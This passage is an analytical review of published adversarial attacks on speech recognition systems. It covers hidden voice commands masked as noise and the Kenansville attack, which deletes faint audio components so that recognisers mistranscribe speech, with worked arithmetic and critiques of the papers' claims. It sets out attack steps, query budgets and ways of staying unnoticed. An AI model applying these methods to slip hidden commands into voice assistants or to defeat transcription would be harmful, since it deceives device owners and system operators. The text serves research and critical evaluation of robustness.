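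Adding high tones exploits an earlier step, the low-pass filter. A file with 48,000 samples a second can hold a 10,000 Hz tone, which most people can hear but a front end with an 8,000 Hz cut-off removes. Abdullah and colleagues expect such a tone, if loud, to mask the command. They add that turning down the volume to escape the tone also makes the speech quieter. The attack depends on the front end filtering the sound before the converter samples it at 16,000 Hz. Without that filter, the tone comes back as an alias at 6,000 Hz, among the frequencies of *s* and *f*.

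Speeding up the speech does change the features. A two-second command played at one and a half times its normal speed yields 131 frames instead of 198, so each phoneme gets fewer frames. Abdullah and colleagues describe the method as discarding samples while keeping the sampling rate, and say that the spectrum stays the same. That can't be true if the program drops samples at regular intervals. Dropping every second sample would double every frequency, moving a formant from 268 Hz to 536 Hz. To keep the frequencies, a program has to remove short stretches of sound and join up the rest, as ordinary tempo controls do. Abdullah and colleagues probably used such a tool, because elsewhere they call the setting an increase in tempo.

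Recognisers cope with fast speech because they are trained on people who talk at different speeds. Carlini and colleagues had already exploited this in a separate attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose internal workings they fully knew. Phonemes in their clips lasted as few as four frames, compared with perhaps a dozen in normal speech. Shortening phonemes this way hardly affects the kind of model Sphinx uses, but it does affect listeners.

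### Twelve systems and twelve phrases

Abdullah and colleagues tested these changes on ten systems that transcribe speech and two that recognise speakers. Seven of the twelve were proprietary. Their program took a fraction of a second to produce each altered version of the audio, using a range of settings. It submitted these versions to the target system and kept the ones that the system still transcribed correctly. The researchers counted a transcript as correct only if it contained the entire phrase, but allowed minor spelling mistakes.

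Every system accepted at least one altered version of every phrase tested on it, which the paper reports as a 100% success rate for each phrase. This rate is not the share of altered recordings that worked. The paper puts that share at roughly 80% for the recordings prepared for the playback tests.

The systems correctly transcribed about 20,000 altered recordings, but all of them come from a handful of phrases, and many are probably different combinations of the same altered words. On the five systems that ran locally, and so had no limit on queries, the program altered each word separately and then joined the versions in every possible combination. Ten versions of each word in a four-word phrase would make 10,000 recordings.

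Abdullah and colleagues used twelve phrases, eight of them for the speech recognisers and most two to four words long. The main four were "pay money", "run browser", "open the door" and "turn on the computer". They tested Sphinx on only the first two. Intel's DeepSpeech could not transcribe any of the four, so they gave it "very well", "the university" and two other phrases from LibriSpeech, the audiobook recordings on which it had been trained. This substitution was consistent with the method, which needs a recording that the target already recognises correctly. But a phrase from the training data is likely to remain recognisable under more distortion than an arbitrary command would.

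They left out activation phrases such as "OK Google" for a similar reason. Assistants are tuned to detect their own activation phrase, so the assistants would have recognized it through more distortion, making the attack look stronger. The choice was cautious, but it also means that nobody tested the full sequence of waking an assistant and then giving it an order.

For the proprietary systems, Abdullah and colleagues needed fewer than ten queries to find a working recording. They made ten versions with steadily longer windows, and at least one almost always worked. Needing so few queries helps an attacker who has to pay for each one or wants to avoid detection. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, but does need access to its transcripts to learn how much the audio can be distorted before transcription fails. Each system was tested on recordings selected using that same system, so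 the high success rates don't measure how well recordings transfer to other systems.

### Played through a loudspeaker

A file sent straight to a recogniser avoids the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone, all of which alter the sound. Abdullah and colleagues therefore also played recordings aloud to seven of the ten speech recognisers, using the most distorted version of each phrase that had worked as a file.

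| System | Transcribed in full | Shortest window (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 of 4 | 1.47 |
| Bing | 4 of 4 | 3.36 |
| Houndify | 3 of 4 | 1.00 |
| IBM | 3 of 4 | 2.42 |
| Wit.ai | 2 of 4 | 1.94 |
| Kaldi with a neural network | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Mozilla DeepSpeech | 15 of 15 | 2.00 |

The Kaldi and DeepSpeech rows need a correction. Kaldi failed on all its original recordings, and its four successes came from less distorted ones that Abdullah and colleagues substituted afterwards. They suspect it failed because its training data contained too little noisy speech. The fifteen DeepSpeech recordings were chosen at random, not for being the most distorted, to check whether longer windows survived playback. Without DeepSpeech, the systems transcribed 16 of 24 recordings on the first attempt and 20 of 24 with the Kaldi replacements.

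Four recordings per system are too few to compare the systems reliably. If each play were an independent trial, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%. Still, even Wit.ai's two successes out of four would be enough for an attacker who can try again with another recording.

The microphone stood one foot (30 cm) from the loudspeaker on a conference table, and the recording then went to the recogniser as a file. Abdullah and colleagues justify the distance by the growing number of internet-connected speakers in homes, one of which an attacker might control remotely. Carlini and colleagues had placed their loudspeakers ten times as far from the phones, and found that recognition failed completely beyond 3.5 metres. To check that the result didn't depend on particular equipment, Abdullah's team repeated the Google test with an iMac as the loudspeaker,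 a Nexus 6 phone as the microphone and white noise at 55 dB in the background. Their results table doesn't list this run separately.

These results describe the services as of early 2019 and don't show whether speech systems of 2025 or 2026 would accept the same recordings.

### The same voice in the noise

A change that leaves the features nearly intact should also preserve the speaker's identity. The tests on two speaker recognition services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, support this.

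To test the identification service, Abdullah and colleagues enrolled sixteen voices, eight male and eight female, and attacked six of them. They made ten altered recordings of each voice, and the service identified the original speaker in all sixty. Random guessing would be right about once in sixteen tries, so chance does not explain this result.

The verification service first checked that the speaker had said a requested phrase, then that the voice matched. Six people recorded "My name is unknown to you" four times each, three times for enrolment and once for the test. The service accepted the altered test recordings of all six.

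The only benefit of the alteration to an attacker is that the recording sounds like noise to people. The method needs a recording of the victim that the service already accepts, which for verification means the victim saying the requested phrase. Playing that recording unaltered would have fooled the service too, unless it had some protection against replay. These tests used audio files, so they don't show whether the voice would still match after playback through a loudspeaker.

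### Do people really hear noise?

The attack depends on people being unable to understand the audio, but Abdullah and colleagues did not test this on listeners. They argue that online participants differ in age, first language, hearing, equipment and surroundings, none of which the experimenter controls, and that no widely accepted measure of unintelligibility exists. They also argue that a small study of their own would add only anecdotes to what psychoacoustics, the science of how people perceive sound, has already established. They put their recordings online so that readers could judge for themselves.

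These reasons are weak. Poor headphones or an unfamiliar accent also make ordinary speech harder to transcribe, so comparing normal and altered clips within the same pool of listeners, as Carlini and colleagues did, removes much of the problem. Psychoacoustics can predict that speech full of sudden jumps will sound harsh, but not how many words listeners will recover from a particular clip. Abdullah and colleagues narrowed down their recordings by settings and then chose the one that sounded worst to them. A clip can sound terrible and still be understandable, and the "Call 911" result shows how far researchers can misjudge their own audio.

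They also argue that their audio is harder to understand than that of Carlini and colleagues because it has more energy at high frequencies. They support this with spectrograms and a small number of samples, but no transcripts. They say that the earlier attack needs full knowledge of the model and at least 32 hours of computation. This is true of Carlini and colleagues' attack on Sphinx, where one command took 32 hours to generate, but their attack on Google's recogniser needed no knowledge of the model.

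Later work casts doubt on transcription as a test of what listeners can understand. In Carlini and colleagues' study, listeners understood 1 of 377 transcribed clips from the Sphinx attack. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, made new clips with the same method and confirmed that people could hardly ever transcribe them. They then set easier tasks for 100 online participants in each experiment. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

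When participants heard a clip forwards and backwards, they picked out the version with English speech 70.6% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the original clips from 2016. They chose the correct missing last word of a familiar phrase, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", 67.6% of the time. They solved 64.6% of simple spoken sums, which required them to make out both numbers and whether to add or subtract. These scores are too high to be explained by chance, but they are far from perfect. The participants also knew that the clips contained hidden messages, so a person busy with something else would probably notice less.

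An attack that relies on the device's owner dismissing the sound as noise can fail even if the owner doesn't catch a word. Realising that a strange noise contains speech may be enough to make the owner check the device. Lepori and Firestone mention the 2019 recordings as an example of attack audio that can sound like speech, but they did not test them.

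## How does deleting faint components cause a wrong transcript?

The deletion attack aims to make the recogniser get a recording wrong while people still understand it, which is the opposite of a hidden command. Abdullah and colleagues named the Kenansville paper after one such error, in which a recogniser transcribed an altered "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in central Florida. In one of the samples they put online, "don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that" became "don't ask me cherimoya drag attack", a WER of 70%.

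### Keeping keywords out of a transcript

In the first version of their paper (2019), Abdullah and colleagues designed the attack for political dissidents. A government can't hire enough people to listen to every phone call, so it uses speech recognition to transcribe calls, searches the transcripts for keywords, and uses speaker recognition to identify the callers. If a dissident's phone altered outgoing speech, the person at the other end could still follow the conversation, but the keywords would be missing from the transcript. Abdullah and colleagues expected governments to lose trust in their systems and to spend more on countermeasures.

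An untargeted attack is enough for this purpose. A search for "protest" fails whether the transcript contains "protein" or nothing at all.

The threat model follows from the dissident's situation. The attack has to be black-box, and the attacker has less computing power than the defender. The attacker can make only a few queries, because many would attract attention. The defender may use any front end and any model, and can monitor incoming queries. The altered speech also has to work over the telephone network and remain clear.

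The version published in May 2021 no longer mentions dissidents and describes a general attacker instead. Abdullah and colleagues also added a worst case in which the attacker can't query the target system, and so has to tune the recording on another recogniser and rely on the attack transferring to the target. The word-level experiment described below doesn't cover that case, because each recording was tuned on the recogniser it was meant to fool.

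### Removing the weakest components

The attack program splits a recording into components, deletes those weaker than a threshold, and adds the rest back together. It sends the result to the recogniser and compares the new transcript with the original. If the transcript hasn't changed, the program raises the threshold and deletes more. If the transcript is wrong, the program lowers the threshold to see whether deleting less also works. It looks for the smallest deletion that causes an error, because each deletion reduces audio quality.

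In the DFT version, the components are frequencies. Before windowing, the toy frame 0, 3, 2, 3, 0, −3, −2, −3 consists of just two waves, one at 1,000 Hz with an amplitude of 3.12 and one at 3,000 Hz with an amplitude of 1.12. Deleting the weaker wave means setting its DFT entry to zero, along with the mirror-image entry in the upper half. Transforming back then gives

0, 2.21, 3.12, 2.21, 0, −2.21, −3.12, −2.21

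The remaining wave keeps its magnitude and phase. The MSE is 0.63, which equals the power of the deleted wave, and the SNR is 9.4 dB.

The other version uses singular spectrum analysis, SSA, which derives its components from the recording itself. In its standard form, SSA slides a short window along the samples and stacks the results as columns of a table. For the samples 2, 4, 3, 2 and a window of two, the table is

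| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Second sample | 4 | 3 | 2 |

SSA then finds the patterns that account for most of the energy in the table. These are the eigenvectors of the table multiplied by its own transpose, and each eigenvalue gives the energy of one pattern. Here, the pattern "both samples equal" has an eigenvalue of 55 and the pattern "samples equal and opposite" has an eigenvalue of 3. Deleting the weaker pattern replaces both numbers in each column with their average, which gives columns of 3, 3.5 and 2.5. The second and third samples each appear in two columns, now with different values, so SSA averages these too. The result is 3, 3.25, 3, 2.5, which is smoother than the original.

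Engineers also delete faint components to remove noise, as Abdullah and colleagues point out. The deletion attack is in effect a noise filter with its threshold set so high that it also removes parts of the speech.

### Why fifteen queries are enough

Abdullah and colleagues use a binary search to find how much they must delete to change the transcript, testing the middle of the remaining range each time. A one-second recording at 16,000 samples a second has 8,001 separate DFT frequencies, so deleting one more frequency at a time might take thousands of queries.

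Suppose that a recogniser fails once the 5,000 weakest frequencies are gone. The program searches for the smallest number of deletions that causes an error. It first deletes 4,000 and gets a correct transcript, so the number must be higher. Deleting 6,000 causes an error, as does deleting 5,000, but deleting 4,500 doesn't. These four queries show that the number is above 4,500 and no higher than 5,000. Each query halves the range, so searching n possible levels takes about log₂ n queries, or 13 for the one-second recording. Abdullah and colleagues stopped after at most 15 queries, enough to distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 levels.

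The method assumes that if one deletion causes an error, every larger deletion does too. But a recogniser could fail with 3,000 frequencies missing, transcribe correctly with 3,500 missing and fail again with 5,000 missing. The search would still find a deletion that causes an error, but perhaps not the smallest one. Abdullah and colleagues leave a more rigorous analysis of the search to future work.

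The paper calls the attack "near real-time" based on someone else's measurement that an Android phone takes about 0.5 ms to compute a DFT of 4,096 samples. But at 16,000 samples a second, those samples take 256 ms to record, and the phone can't transform a word until the caller has finished saying it. A live call also leaves no time to tune the threshold for each word, so a dissident would have to choose one in advance.

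### A small deletion can empty a whole band

The logarithm in the front end is one reason why deleting something faint might matter. Take a recording of two steady tones in separate mel bands, one with an amplitude of 1 and one with an amplitude of 0.05. The power of a tone is half its squared amplitude, so the weak tone has a power of 0.00125 and the whole recording 0.50125. Deleting the weak tone therefore gives an SNR of

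10·log₁₀(0.50125 / 0.00125) = 26 dB

Before the deletion, the weak tone's band is 26 dB below the strong tone's. Afterwards it contains no energy. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so front ends set a floor. If the floor is 80 dB below the strongest band, the weak band drops by 54 dB, from −26 dB to −80 dB.

Other changes of the same size have much less effect on the features:

| Change, each with an SNR of 26 dB | Strong band | Weak band |
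|---|---|---|
| Delete the weak tone | no change | −54 dB |
| Double the weak tone's amplitude | no change | +6 dB |
| Raise the strong tone's amplitude from 1 to 1.05 | +0.4 dB | no change |

Whisper has a floor of this kind. Its published code takes the base-10 logarithm of the power in each band and raises any value more than 8 below the highest to exactly 8 below it. One unit equals 10 dB, so the floor is 80 dB below the peak. The code then adds 4 to each value and divides the result by 4, which compresses the values into a range of 2. The 54 dB drop takes up 1.35 of that range.

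Some front ends are less sensitive to these deletions because they take ln(1 + |X|), which changes little when a component with |X| close to zero is removed. With magnitudes of 1 and 0.05, deleting the weak tone would lower its value only from 0.049 to 0, while the strong tone would stay at 0.693. With this formula, the effect of a deletion depends on how the system scales its recordings.

An empty band does not always cause an error. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, found that deletions with an SNR above 20 dB barely raised the WER of newer recognisers. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, a set of results from a toolkit for testing models under attack, reports a WER of 11% for Deep Speech 2 at 30 dB, compared with 10% on unaltered speech.

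### Why the gap partly fills up again

Unlike the front end in the two-tone example, real front ends don't measure the deleted frequency separately from other frequencies, because they analyze much shorter stretches of sound than the attack does.

The DFT of a word lasting half a second has entries 2 Hz apart. The entries of a 25 ms frame are 40 Hz apart, and a Hamming window spreads each wave by about 80 Hz on either side. Deleting one entry from the word's DFT therefore leaves no gap in the frame's spectrum. To create a gap, the attack must delete nearly all of the roughly 80 neighbouring entries in a range of about 160 Hz.

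Even then, some energy leaks in from further away. If a strong tone lies 1,000 Hz from the emptied band and falls between two DFT entries, a Hamming window can leave the band at around −50 dB, so it would fall by about 24 dB instead of 54. Whisper uses a Hann window, which fades to zero at its edges and leaks much less at that distance, so the band could still reach the floor.

The toy frame has the same leakage on a larger scale. Deleting the 3,000 Hz wave changes its three log-mel values from (2.02, 3.71, 2.74) to (2.02, 3.68, 1.89). The third value falls by only 0.85 because the window spreads part of the 1,000 Hz wave into the 2,000 Hz entry, which the third filter also covers. In a system that uses MFCCs, the cosine transform passes this change on to every coefficient, from (8.47, −0.63, −1.33) to (7.58, 0.11, −1.72).

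Timing causes a further complication. Each wave in a whole-word DFT lasts for the entire word. A short sound, such as the burst of a *t*, is a sum of many such waves that cancel out everywhere else, and deleting some of them upsets the cancellation. Take a "word" of eight samples, with sound in the first half and silence in the second:

1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0

Its DFT magnitudes are 0, 1.08, 0, 2.61, 4, 2.61, 0, 1.08. Deleting the two entries of 1.08 gives

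0.75, −1.10, 1.10, −0.75 | 0.25, 0.10, −0.10, −0.25

The silent half now contains sound. The DFT of the four samples in the first half had magnitudes of 0, 0, 4, 0 before the deletion and has 0, 0.5, 3.71, 0.5 after it. By setting two entries of the long DFT to zero, the attack made two zero entries of the short DFT nonzero.

An attacker could instead cut the recording into shorter segments and delete the faint components from each one separately. *Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (2023) describes the attack this way, with the share of components to delete as the only setting. Shorter segments bring the deletion closer to what the front end measures, but two or three overlapping frames span each join between segments, and a frequency deleted from one segment may still be present in the next.

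### A thousand words on five recognisers

Abdullah and colleagues tested the attack on recordings of the 1,000 most common English words. They used recordings of single words because extracting words from recorded sentences is unreliable, and keeping only the extracted words that a good recogniser gets right would favour clear speech. They attacked two Google services (one for ordinary audio, one trained on phone calls), Facebook's Wit, Mozilla's version of Deep Speech 1, and CMU Sphinx.

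For each system, they plotted the share of words transcribed correctly against the MSE. They set the limit of acceptable distortion at the average MSE of GSM, the speech compression used in second-generation mobile networks, and counted any audio beyond it as unintelligible. As distortion increased, the attacks caused errors on at least 85% of the words before reaching that limit. The 2019 and 2021 versions of the paper give the same figure.

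Deep Speech 1 failed soonest of the recognisers tested. Google's phone-call model withstood both versions of the attack better than its ordinary model, which Abdullah and colleagues attribute to training on noisy audio. Sphinx, which uses older statistical methods, did about as well as Wit, and both did better than Google's ordinary model against DFT deletion.

SSA deletion needed less distortion than DFT deletion to cause a wrong transcript. It brought every system down to 50% or fewer correct words before the MSE reached 0.01, a level at which Abdullah and colleagues heard no loss of quality. Near the GSM limit, Sphinx resisted SSA better than any other system.

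Abdullah and colleagues call the GSM limit "extremely conservative" because ordinary phone calls often exceed it and people still understand them. They measured an average MSE of 0.0181 for speech sent over a modern LTE network. But the fact that people can understand some audio above the limit doesn't show that they can understand audio below it. Listeners barely notice the distortion from a speech codec, and a deletion with the same MSE could sound quite different. A later paper, *Attacks as Defenses* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022), acknowledges that error measures of this kind are a poor guide to intelligibility.

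An MSE of 0.01 may also be a larger change than it seems. Neither version of the Kenansville paper gives the scale of the samples. If they run from −1 to 1, a common convention, speech rarely has a power above 0.1, so an MSE of 0.01 would usually mean an SNR of 10 dB or less. That is far more distortion than in the two-tone example, and could help explain why tests above 20 dB found so little effect. At exactly 20 dB, Armory's WER for Deep Speech 2 was already 27%. Olivier and Raj suggest another reason for the difference, that the published samples were of lower quality than their own test recordings. The attack may work best on speech that is already hard to recognise.

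Single words are probably also easy to attack, because they give the recogniser no context for correcting a mistake. In sentences, deleting components from a single phoneme can still cause errors. Abdullah and colleagues noticed that stronger deletions made the output less similar to the original word, and that recognisers often returned nothing. This would be better for a dissident, because a search could still find a keyword that had been replaced by a similar-sounding word.

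### Would any damage have the same effect?

Abdullah and colleagues ran three simpler attacks on Google's recogniser to check whether random damage to speech causes failures just as easily as deleting faint components. If it did, the role of faint components would need no special explanation. The team measured quality with PESQ, a telephone industry standard that estimates how listeners would rate the audio, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

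| Change | Errors | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| White noise over the whole word | 35% | 1.06 |
| Delete 20% of the frames, 20 ms each | 26% | 2.6 |
| Delete 35% of the frames, 35 ms each | 71% | 1.7 |
| Impulse: 1% of the samples in one phoneme | 10% | not given |
| Impulse: all samples in one phoneme | 43% | not given |

Abdullah and colleagues used 100 recordings of single words for the white noise and frame deletion tests. The frame deletion test appears only in the 2021 version. For the impulse tests, they took sentences from TIMIT, a standard collection of American English speech, and replaced samples in one phoneme with the largest value in the recording. They could easily hear the impulses.

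The white noise result is the most informative, because the recogniser still got about two-thirds of the words right even though the noise had pushed the audio quality almost to the bottom of the scale. Recognisers tolerate some kinds of damage much better than others.

The comparison still favours the deletion attack. Abdullah and colleagues tuned each deletion with up to 15 queries but report only one average for white noise, and louder noise would eventually have defeated the recogniser too. They compare these results with a 100% success rate for their own attack, although the word-level figure within the GSM limit was "at least 85%". They give no PESQ score for the deletion attack and rely on a listening study to show that its audio quality is better. A fairer test would tune every kind of damage the same way and compare error rates at equal audio quality.

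### Missing detail or unfamiliar gaps?

Abdullah and colleagues see the attack's success as support for their hypothesis that recognisers depend on faint detail that people ignore. They add that this dependence may also cause some errors on ordinary recordings.

The two-tone example makes this plausible, because on a logarithmic scale a band at −26 dB is well above the floor, and a model can use it almost as easily as a loud one. Some faint components also carry information, such as the hiss of an *f*, which is weak compared with a vowel. If the program ranks components over the whole word, it may delete the hiss early. Listeners wouldn't hear it either, but they may be better at guessing the word from what remains.

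Abdullah and colleagues propose a different explanation in *Attacks as Defenses*, which uses similar deletions to make audio tests that humans can pass and machines can't. Real recordings always contain some background noise, so no frequency is completely empty. A model trained on them has had no examples of a spectrum with empty frequencies, and may respond to one unpredictably, even if the deleted parts carried no useful information.

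Adding faint white noise helps distinguish the two explanations, because it fills the holes but can't restore the lost detail. If recognisers fail because they need that detail, the noise shouldn't help. When Abdullah and colleagues tried this on commercial recognisers, the attack needed much more distortion to succeed, which supports the idea that the holes themselves are a problem. However, the test favoured the recognisers, because the attack counted as a failure if even one of the 230 noisy copies of a recording produced a non-empty transcript.

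The claim that such holes never occur in training is also too strong. MP3 compression drops faint components that listeners are unlikely to notice, and the audiobooks in LibriSpeech came from MP3 files. A noise filter in the front end may also produce nearly empty bands, and these would be common in the input of a model trained with that filter. The attack's holes could still be deeper or in unusual places. Both explanations may be partly right, since deleting a component removes information and leaves a hole.

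### Does the weakness lie in the front end or in the model?

In the 2019 version, Abdullah and colleagues blamed the convolutional layers of Deep Speech 2 because the layer-by-layer measurements described earlier showed the largest changes there. The 2021 version omits this experiment.

These measurements begin after the front end, so they don't include how much the spectrogram had already changed before it reached the first layer. In the two-tone example, deleting the faint tone changes the waveform by 5%, measured by the same ratio of lengths that Abdullah and colleagues used for the layers. The two bands, in decibels above the floor, go from (80, 54) to (80, 0), a change of 56%. A front end with a clipped logarithm can therefore make the change eleven times larger on its own. A real spectrogram has many more bands, most of which might stay the same, so the increase would usually be smaller.

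A large change in the features doesn't by itself determine the transcript, and the word-level results suggest that the model matters a great deal. The tested versions of Deep Speech 1 and Sphinx both use MFCCs, yet Deep Speech 1 failed much sooner. Their MFCC settings may differ, but the models differ far more. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that Deep Speech 1 had learned certain words or phrases too closely. SSA deletion also suggests that the model matters, because the attack worked at least as well with components that these front ends don't compute.

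A more direct test would keep the front end fixed and change only the training data. Abdullah and colleagues did something close to this with small models that recognise ten keywords. Models trained on speech with deleted components resisted the attack somewhat better than the original model, but were less accurate on ordinary speech.

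## How few frames have to change?

The deletions that fooled five recognisers on a thousand words ran the full length of each recording. In the abstract of the Kenansville paper, however, Abdullah and colleagues claim error rates as high as 100% "by modifying only a few frames of audio". They base this claim on other experiments, in which they damaged only one phoneme in each sentence.

### One phoneme in a sentence

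The experiment used ten sentences from each of 24 TIMIT speakers, three men and three women from each of four American regions. The 240 recordings contained 7,600 phonemes. For each phoneme, the experiment applied the deletion attack to that sound alone and sent the whole sentence to a recogniser.

One version of the test tuned each deletion with the same binary search as before. Another measured the effect on the rest of the sentence by dropping half of all the coefficients in a single 31 ms window, without a search. Abdullah and colleagues give 31 ms as the average length of a phoneme in their data. At 16,000 samples a second, the window holds 496 samples and 249 separate frequencies, so about 124 frequencies disappear.

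A 25 ms frame overlaps the window if it starts inside the window or less than 25 ms before it. Frames start every 10 ms, so five or six start within this 56 ms span. A three-second sentence has 298 frames, so the deletion affects about 2% of them. At most one of the affected frames lies wholly inside the window, and the rest also contain unaltered speech.

The figure of 31 ms fits poorly with the paper's own counts. There are about 32 phonemes per recording, so at 31 ms each, a sentence would last one second. One of the sentences is "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", which is too long to say in a second. TIMIT sentences last about three seconds on average, which makes a phoneme about 95 ms long, pauses included. If the program altered whole phonemes, a typical deletion affected about 12 frames, which is still only 4% of the sentence.

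Abdullah and colleagues say that they can make a recogniser get any word wrong by altering the whole word, but that altering only one phoneme may not be enough, especially if the phoneme is silent.

### Why vowels were the most vulnerable

DFT deletion caused errors more often when applied to vowels than to other phonemes on every recogniser tested, and vowels generally needed less deletion. All phonemes were about equally vulnerable to SSA deletion.

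Abdullah and colleagues suggest that vowels are vulnerable because they are the most common phonemes in English and their formants follow a regular pattern. A model might overfit to that pattern, so that a small departure from it causes an error. They also point out that many front ends compute a DFT, so deleting DFT entries directly changes what the model has learned to use. By contrast, an SSA component mixes several frequencies, and removing it may not completely remove any of them.

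They did not test these explanations. The overfitting explanation is doubtful, because a model trains on more examples of common sounds, which normally makes overfitting less likely. Length may also matter. Vowels tend to last longer than consonants such as *t*, so altering a whole vowel changes more frames. A 100 ms vowel overlaps 12 or 13 frames, while a 30 ms burst overlaps only five or six.

The shape of the spectrum offers another possible explanation. Suppose that a vowel has nearly all its energy below 4,000 Hz and is 40 dB weaker above that, while a hiss has equal energy everywhere apart from random variation. Deleting the weaker half of the frequencies then has very different effects:

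| Sound | Power removed | SNR | Effect on the mel bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 0.01% | 40 dB | Bands above 4,000 Hz lose almost everything |
| Hiss | 15% | 8 dB | Each band drops by about 0.7 dB on average |

The hiss loses far more power, but its deleted frequencies are scattered among others that remain, so no band is empty. This would explain why vowels needed less distortion. Whether it also explains the SSA result depends on the length of the SSA window, which the paper doesn't give. With a short window, each component covers a broad range of frequencies, as Abdullah and colleagues say. With a long one, the components of a steady sound come close to single frequencies, so SSA should also have affected vowels most.

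The distortion they report for the phoneme tests is also hard to interpret. They describe the average MSE of 0.0067 as an order of magnitude below the 0.0181 they measured on an LTE call, but it is only 2.7 times smaller. If 0.0067 were the average over a three-second sentence with only 31 ms altered, the MSE within those 31 ms would be about 0.65. That is implausibly high, because deleting frequencies can't remove more power than the sound had, and even a full-volume pure tone has a power of only 0.5 when samples run from −1 to 1. They probably averaged over a shorter stretch or used a different scale.

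### How one damaged sound reaches other words

Abdullah and colleagues found that damaging one phoneme also changed other words in the transcript, an effect they call "ASR poisoning". They attribute this to recognisers using the words they have already transcribed to predict the next one.

Many recognisers do work this way. They choose each new word by its probability given the audio and the words so far. Suppose the last word of "turn off the heat" sounds slightly more like "heat" (a score of 0.5) than "feet" (0.4). The recogniser multiplies these scores by the probability of each word in context (all figures are invented):

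| Words so far | Score for "heat" | Score for "feet" |
|---|---|---|
| "turn off the" | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.4 × 0.0001 = 0.00004 |
| "ten of the" | 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 | 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004 |

If damaging the vowel in "turn" makes the recogniser transcribe "turn off" as "ten of", the last word is also wrong, although nobody altered that part of the recording.

This can't explain every case. Deep Speech is trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), and models of this kind output a letter or a blank for each frame. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026), a study of attacks on current recognisers, describes these outputs as conditionally independent across frames. Such a model doesn't use its earlier output unless it is combined with a separate language model, and the Deep Speech 2 in the phoneme tests had none. Its transcripts still changed more than they would if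 only one word in ten were affected.

The damage must therefore also spread inside the network. In a convolutional layer that spans 11 frames, six altered input frames affect 16 output frames. Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *AdvPulse* that a short disturbance alters the internal state of recurrent layers, which carries its effect on to later frames. The front end can also spread the damage. If it subtracts each band's average over the whole recording, a 54 dB drop in six of 298 frames shifts that band by about 1 dB in all the others.

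Speech has no sharp boundaries between phonemes. According to *On the Use/Misuse of the Term 'Phoneme'* (2019), one sound can influence its neighbours across entire syllables, so damaging one phoneme also removes evidence about the sounds around it.

In the paper's own examples, errors don't spread only forward from the altered phoneme. Google's recogniser turned "the emperor had a mean temper" into "syempre Hanuman Temple", although the altered phoneme was apparently in "temper", the last word. "Then the choreographer must arbitrate" became "Democrat ographer must arbitrate". The altered phoneme was in "choreographer", yet the two words before it changed while the two after it stayed the same, although "must" also became "messed" in the version that Abdullah and colleagues put online. A recogniser can revise earlier words in the light of later ones if it compares whole sentences before choosing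 one, or if it uses a network that processes the recording in both directions.

Context can also repair damage. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) tested WhisperX, a transcription tool built on Whisper, on slips of the tongue. WhisperX transcribed words said by mistake more accurately when speakers broke off partway through them than when they finished them, possibly because an incomplete word points less strongly to one reading and the model relies more on context. Relying on context could also help a recogniser recover from a damaged phoneme if it got the surrounding words right.

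### Does a similarity of 0.36 mean seven wrong words?

To measure the effect on whole sentences, Abdullah and colleagues compared the transcripts of the original and altered recordings by cosine similarity. With aᵢ and bᵢ for the number of times word i appears in each transcript,

cos(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σᵢ aᵢ² · √Σᵢ bᵢ²)

"Turn off the heat" has four words, "turn of the heat now" has five, and they share three, so their similarity is 3/√(4·5) = 0.67. Identical transcripts score 1, and transcripts with no words in common score 0.

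The average similarity after DFT deletion was 0.36 for Wit, 0.4 for Deep Speech 1, 0.7 for Deep Speech 2 and 0.78 for Google's ordinary model. Assuming sentences of ten words, Abdullah and colleagues conclude that one damaged phoneme can make Wit get "the next seven words" wrong, compared with two of the next ten for Google. They probably multiplied ten by one minus the similarity, which gives 6.4 and 2.2.

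That calculation is right only if the recogniser replaces each lost word with exactly one wrong word. Other errors in a sentence of ten different words give other results:

| Change to the transcript | Correct words left | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Six words replaced | 4 | 0.40 |
| Six words missing | 4 | 0.63 |
| Six words added | 10 | 0.79 |
| All words in reverse order | 10 | 1.00 |

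A score like Google's could therefore come from transcripts that contain every original word, or from transcripts that are missing more words than estimated. If missing words were the only errors, a similarity of 0.78 would mean that about four words in ten had disappeared.

Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on where the errors are, so it can't be used to show that they come after the damaged phoneme. Wit's score is too low to be explained by such errors alone. If the damage is equally likely to be in any of the ten words, and ruins that word and all later ones, then an average of 5.5 words are wrong. The average similarity would be 0.45 if a wrong word replaced each ruined one, and 0.61 if the ruined words were missing. Wit and Deep Speech 1 both scored lower, so either earlier words changed as well or the recognisers added words.

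An average doesn't describe a typical sentence either. Wit transcribed the eleven words about the dark suit as "nope", and "masquerade parties tax one's imagination" as "stop". If it replaced 64% of the sentences with a single wrong word like this and transcribed the rest as before, its average would also be 0.36, although no sentence would have exactly seven wrong words.

Errors on ordinary recordings can be just as uneven. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared dictation systems and found that four of them left out 26–32% of the words in whispered speech. But each failed badly on only five or six of the 16 clips, and lost two to four almost entirely. Some of the words were lost before recognition. For Qwen, one of the systems, relaxing the speech detector's settings reduced the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%. A commercial service could also lose part of a sentence outside its speech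 model.

Abdullah and colleagues think the recognisers differ because of their design. They suggest that Google's recurrent layers may give less weight to earlier words, but they had no access to that model. They attribute the gap between the two versions of Deep Speech to the features, since one version used MFCCs and the other learned its own from spectrograms. But the cosine transform in MFCCs spreads a change across the coefficients of one frame, not to other frames. Differences in training data, or a language model in Deep Speech 1, could explain the gap equally well.

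They also found no clear link between phoneme type and cosine similarity. This is odd if damaged vowels cause more errors, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results. Perhaps damaged vowels cause errors more often, but the errors caused by damaged consonants change more words.

### Can one phoneme hide a speaker?

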